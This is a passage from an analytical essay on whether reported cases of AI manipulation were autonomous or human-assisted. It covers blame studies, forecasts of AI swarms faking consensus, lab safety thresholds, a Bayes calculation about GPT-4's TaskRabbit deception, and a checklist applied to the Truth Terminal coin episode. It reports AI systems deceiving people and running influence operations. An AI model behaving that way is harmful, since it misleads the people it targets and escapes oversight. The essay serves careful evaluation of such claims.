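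Descriptions of autonomy can also change whom people blame. Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, had people work with a robot that had either more or less autonomy. When the robot had more, participants gave it more of the credit and blame, and less to themselves and the other people involved. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, changed only the wording, describing an AI system that produced a picture as either a tool or an agent. The wording affected how human-like the system seemed, and with it how readers divided responsibility among the people who had worked on the picture.

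The results for persuasion are different. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told one group that an expert AI had written it, another that a human policy expert had, and a third nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although over 90% of the people who saw a label believed it. However, the experiment did not compare an autonomous AI with a supervised one.

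There is little evidence about manipulation threats specifically. None of these four experiments measured how dangerous people think AI manipulation is, or compared reactions to the same incident described with and without the human help. Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by showing one random group OpenAI's five bullet points and another the six steps from ARC's log, then asking both groups how likely GPT-4 is to deceive people unprompted, who was responsible, and what governments should do. The robot and art studies suggest that the first group would be more alarmed and would blame the researchers less, but this is a guess.

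If the guess is right, a company can use the word "autonomous" to sell a product, a critic of AI can use it to raise an alarm, and an operator can use it to shift blame onto the software. Readers have reason to be a little suspicious of the word when any of them uses it.

### What formal assessments rest on

Researchers, governments and AI companies have judged the risk of manipulation more carefully. A useful test of each judgement is how much it would change if people turned out to be supervising the agents closely.

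The forecast that relies most on agents is by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), whose *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* appeared in *Science* in January. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that have persistent identities and memories, coordinate toward a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, work across platforms and need little human oversight. They expect such swarms to infiltrate communities and fake a consensus. They base the forecast mainly on abilities that models have already shown separately, and do not report a swarm that has done all of this.

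The definition of a swarm includes little human oversight, but most of the predicted harm could happen even with close oversight. By the earlier arithmetic, four people could approve every reply from a thousand accounts, and their targets would see the same false consensus. Autonomy has more effect on cost and on how fast the swarm adapts. Some operators who couldn't afford a swarm that needs four employees could afford one that needs none.

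Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that fears about AI and elections go beyond the evidence. People don't necessarily consume more misleading content when more is produced, because they already have far more to read than they can manage. Mass persuasion is also hard, and voters have many other reasons for their choices, such as party loyalty. This argument hardly depends on how independently the agents work, because an agent that writes a million posts unaided has as much trouble finding readers as a team of people would.

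Russia's Internet Research Agency, which employed people to run fake accounts, targeted Americans on Twitter in 2016. Researchers later found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts, and found no measurable effect on opinions or voting. Schroeder and colleagues see a human operation with limits that AI could remove, while a sceptic could argue that the audience was never going to be persuaded. The disagreement is partly about what held the campaign back. Agents would help a lot if it lacked labour, but much less if it lacked interested readers.

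Simon and Altay's argument is stronger for posts and articles than for conversations. Much of their evidence comes from elections held before capable agents were cheap, and an agent that befriends someone over several months does more than add to content that nobody reads. The "(Yet)" in their title allows for this.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which an international panel of experts wrote for governments, finds that AI-generated content can change beliefs in experiments about as well as human writing. It also finds that people have used AI for manipulation in the real world, but not widely so far. The report treats manipulation mainly as malicious use, in which a person intends harm, and discusses loss of control over AI separately. Its conclusion would therefore still hold if people turned out to have directed every known case of AI manipulation.

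OpenAI and Google DeepMind appeared to move in opposite directions on persuasion in 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, originally tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy, and OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. The revised framework tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations.

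In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale.

These decisions conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI removed the category because it was deciding which internal process should deal with persuasion, while Google DeepMind added one because it decided that a sufficiently manipulative model would need special safeguards. The changes aren't evidence that OpenAI's models had become less persuasive or that any model had reached Google DeepMind's threshold. Neither decision requires an agent to act alone, and Google DeepMind's threshold applies to cases where a person misuses the model.

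Anthropic's upper threshold for influence operations, by contrast, depends directly on how independently the agent acts, because it allows less than 10% human oversight. An undisclosed hint in Anthropic's simulated campaigns would therefore matter a great deal when judging whether an agent meets that threshold, but would make little difference to Simon and Altay's argument or to Google DeepMind's threshold.

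### Two opposite errors

One error is to credit a model with what people did. A simple calculation, using Bayes' rule, shows how much this can distort a judgement:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance if it is false)

Suppose that in 2023 someone thought there was a 20% chance that GPT-4 could arrange a deception like the TaskRabbit one unaided. The odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Suppose also that an unaided success would be eight times as likely if the claim were true, while a success with a hint and a human at the browser would be only 1.5 times as likely. (Both numbers are invented.)

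| What the reader believes happened | Odds after | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 did it unaided | 2 | 67% |
| GPT-4 did it with the help in the log | 0.375 | 27% |
| Four separate cases with that much help | 1.27 | 56% |

The last row can mislead people who read a lot of news. Vice, Gizmodo, The Spectator Australia and Harari all described the same run. A reader who vaguely remembers these accounts as four separate incidents will be far more confident than the evidence allows, even if each account includes all the human help.

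This error can also lead defenders to choose the wrong response. If an AI schemed by itself, the remedy is to change the model or take away its tools, but if a person directed it, investigators also need to find that person, close the accounts and trace the money.

The other error is to dismiss a threat because people were involved. A different claim is that a person using GPT-4 can deceive a stranger cheaply. This claim already assumes human help, so learning that a person helped barely weakens it. A fraudster would willingly do the manual steps. The same applies to influence operations, which can affect their targets in the same way whoever chose the aim.

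Dismissals of this kind also go out of date. The researcher in the TaskRabbit test did the browsing because ARC had no tool for it. Agents now browse for themselves, and in recent evaluations they have solved CAPTCHAs without hiring anyone. In 2023 it was reasonable to say that GPT-4 couldn't have completed the task alone, but it would be a mistake to conclude the same about a current agent from the log of that test.

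Both errors come from treating a model's independence as a measure of its danger. Evaluators have to exclude human help when judging what a model can do alone, but include it when judging what people can do with the model.

### Questions to ask about a report of AI manipulation

Moneycessity, in *This AI Just Changed Investing Forever*, called Truth Terminal the first example of an AI manipulating humans into giving it money to pursue its goals. Six questions help to test a claim like this:

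1. **Who gave the earliest account, and what has the retelling dropped?** Ayrey did, in posts and interviews. He said that he filtered the bot's output, and the popular version left this out.
2. **What had people set up beforehand?** Ayrey trained the model on his own conversations and ran its account. A stranger created the coin.
3. **What did people choose or approve along the way?** Ayrey chose which posts it answered and which lines of text to develop, and checked the results. The number of drafts he rejected would be very useful to know.
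4. **What did the AI do that nobody had told it to do?** It produced the jokes and kept returning to the same theme. Ayrey says that it also decided to promote the coin after somebody tagged it, though the endorsement still had to go through him.
5. **Did the AI's message change what anyone did, and were they deceived?** Protos argues that Andreessen knew he was giving his $50,000 to Ayrey, in which case nobody tricked him. Traders did buy the coin after the endorsement, but swarms of promotional bots were pushing it too, and many buyers probably just hoped to sell at a higher price.
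6. **Would it have worked with a person in the AI's place?** Perhaps not as well. Lazar reports that the price plunged when someone wrongly concluded from a spelling mistake that Truth Terminal wasn't an AI. Part of what buyers were paying for was the belief that a machine had written the posts. Ayrey, who reported holding tokens worth over $800,000, had been open about his filtering. A less honest operator could hide it and profit from the same belief.
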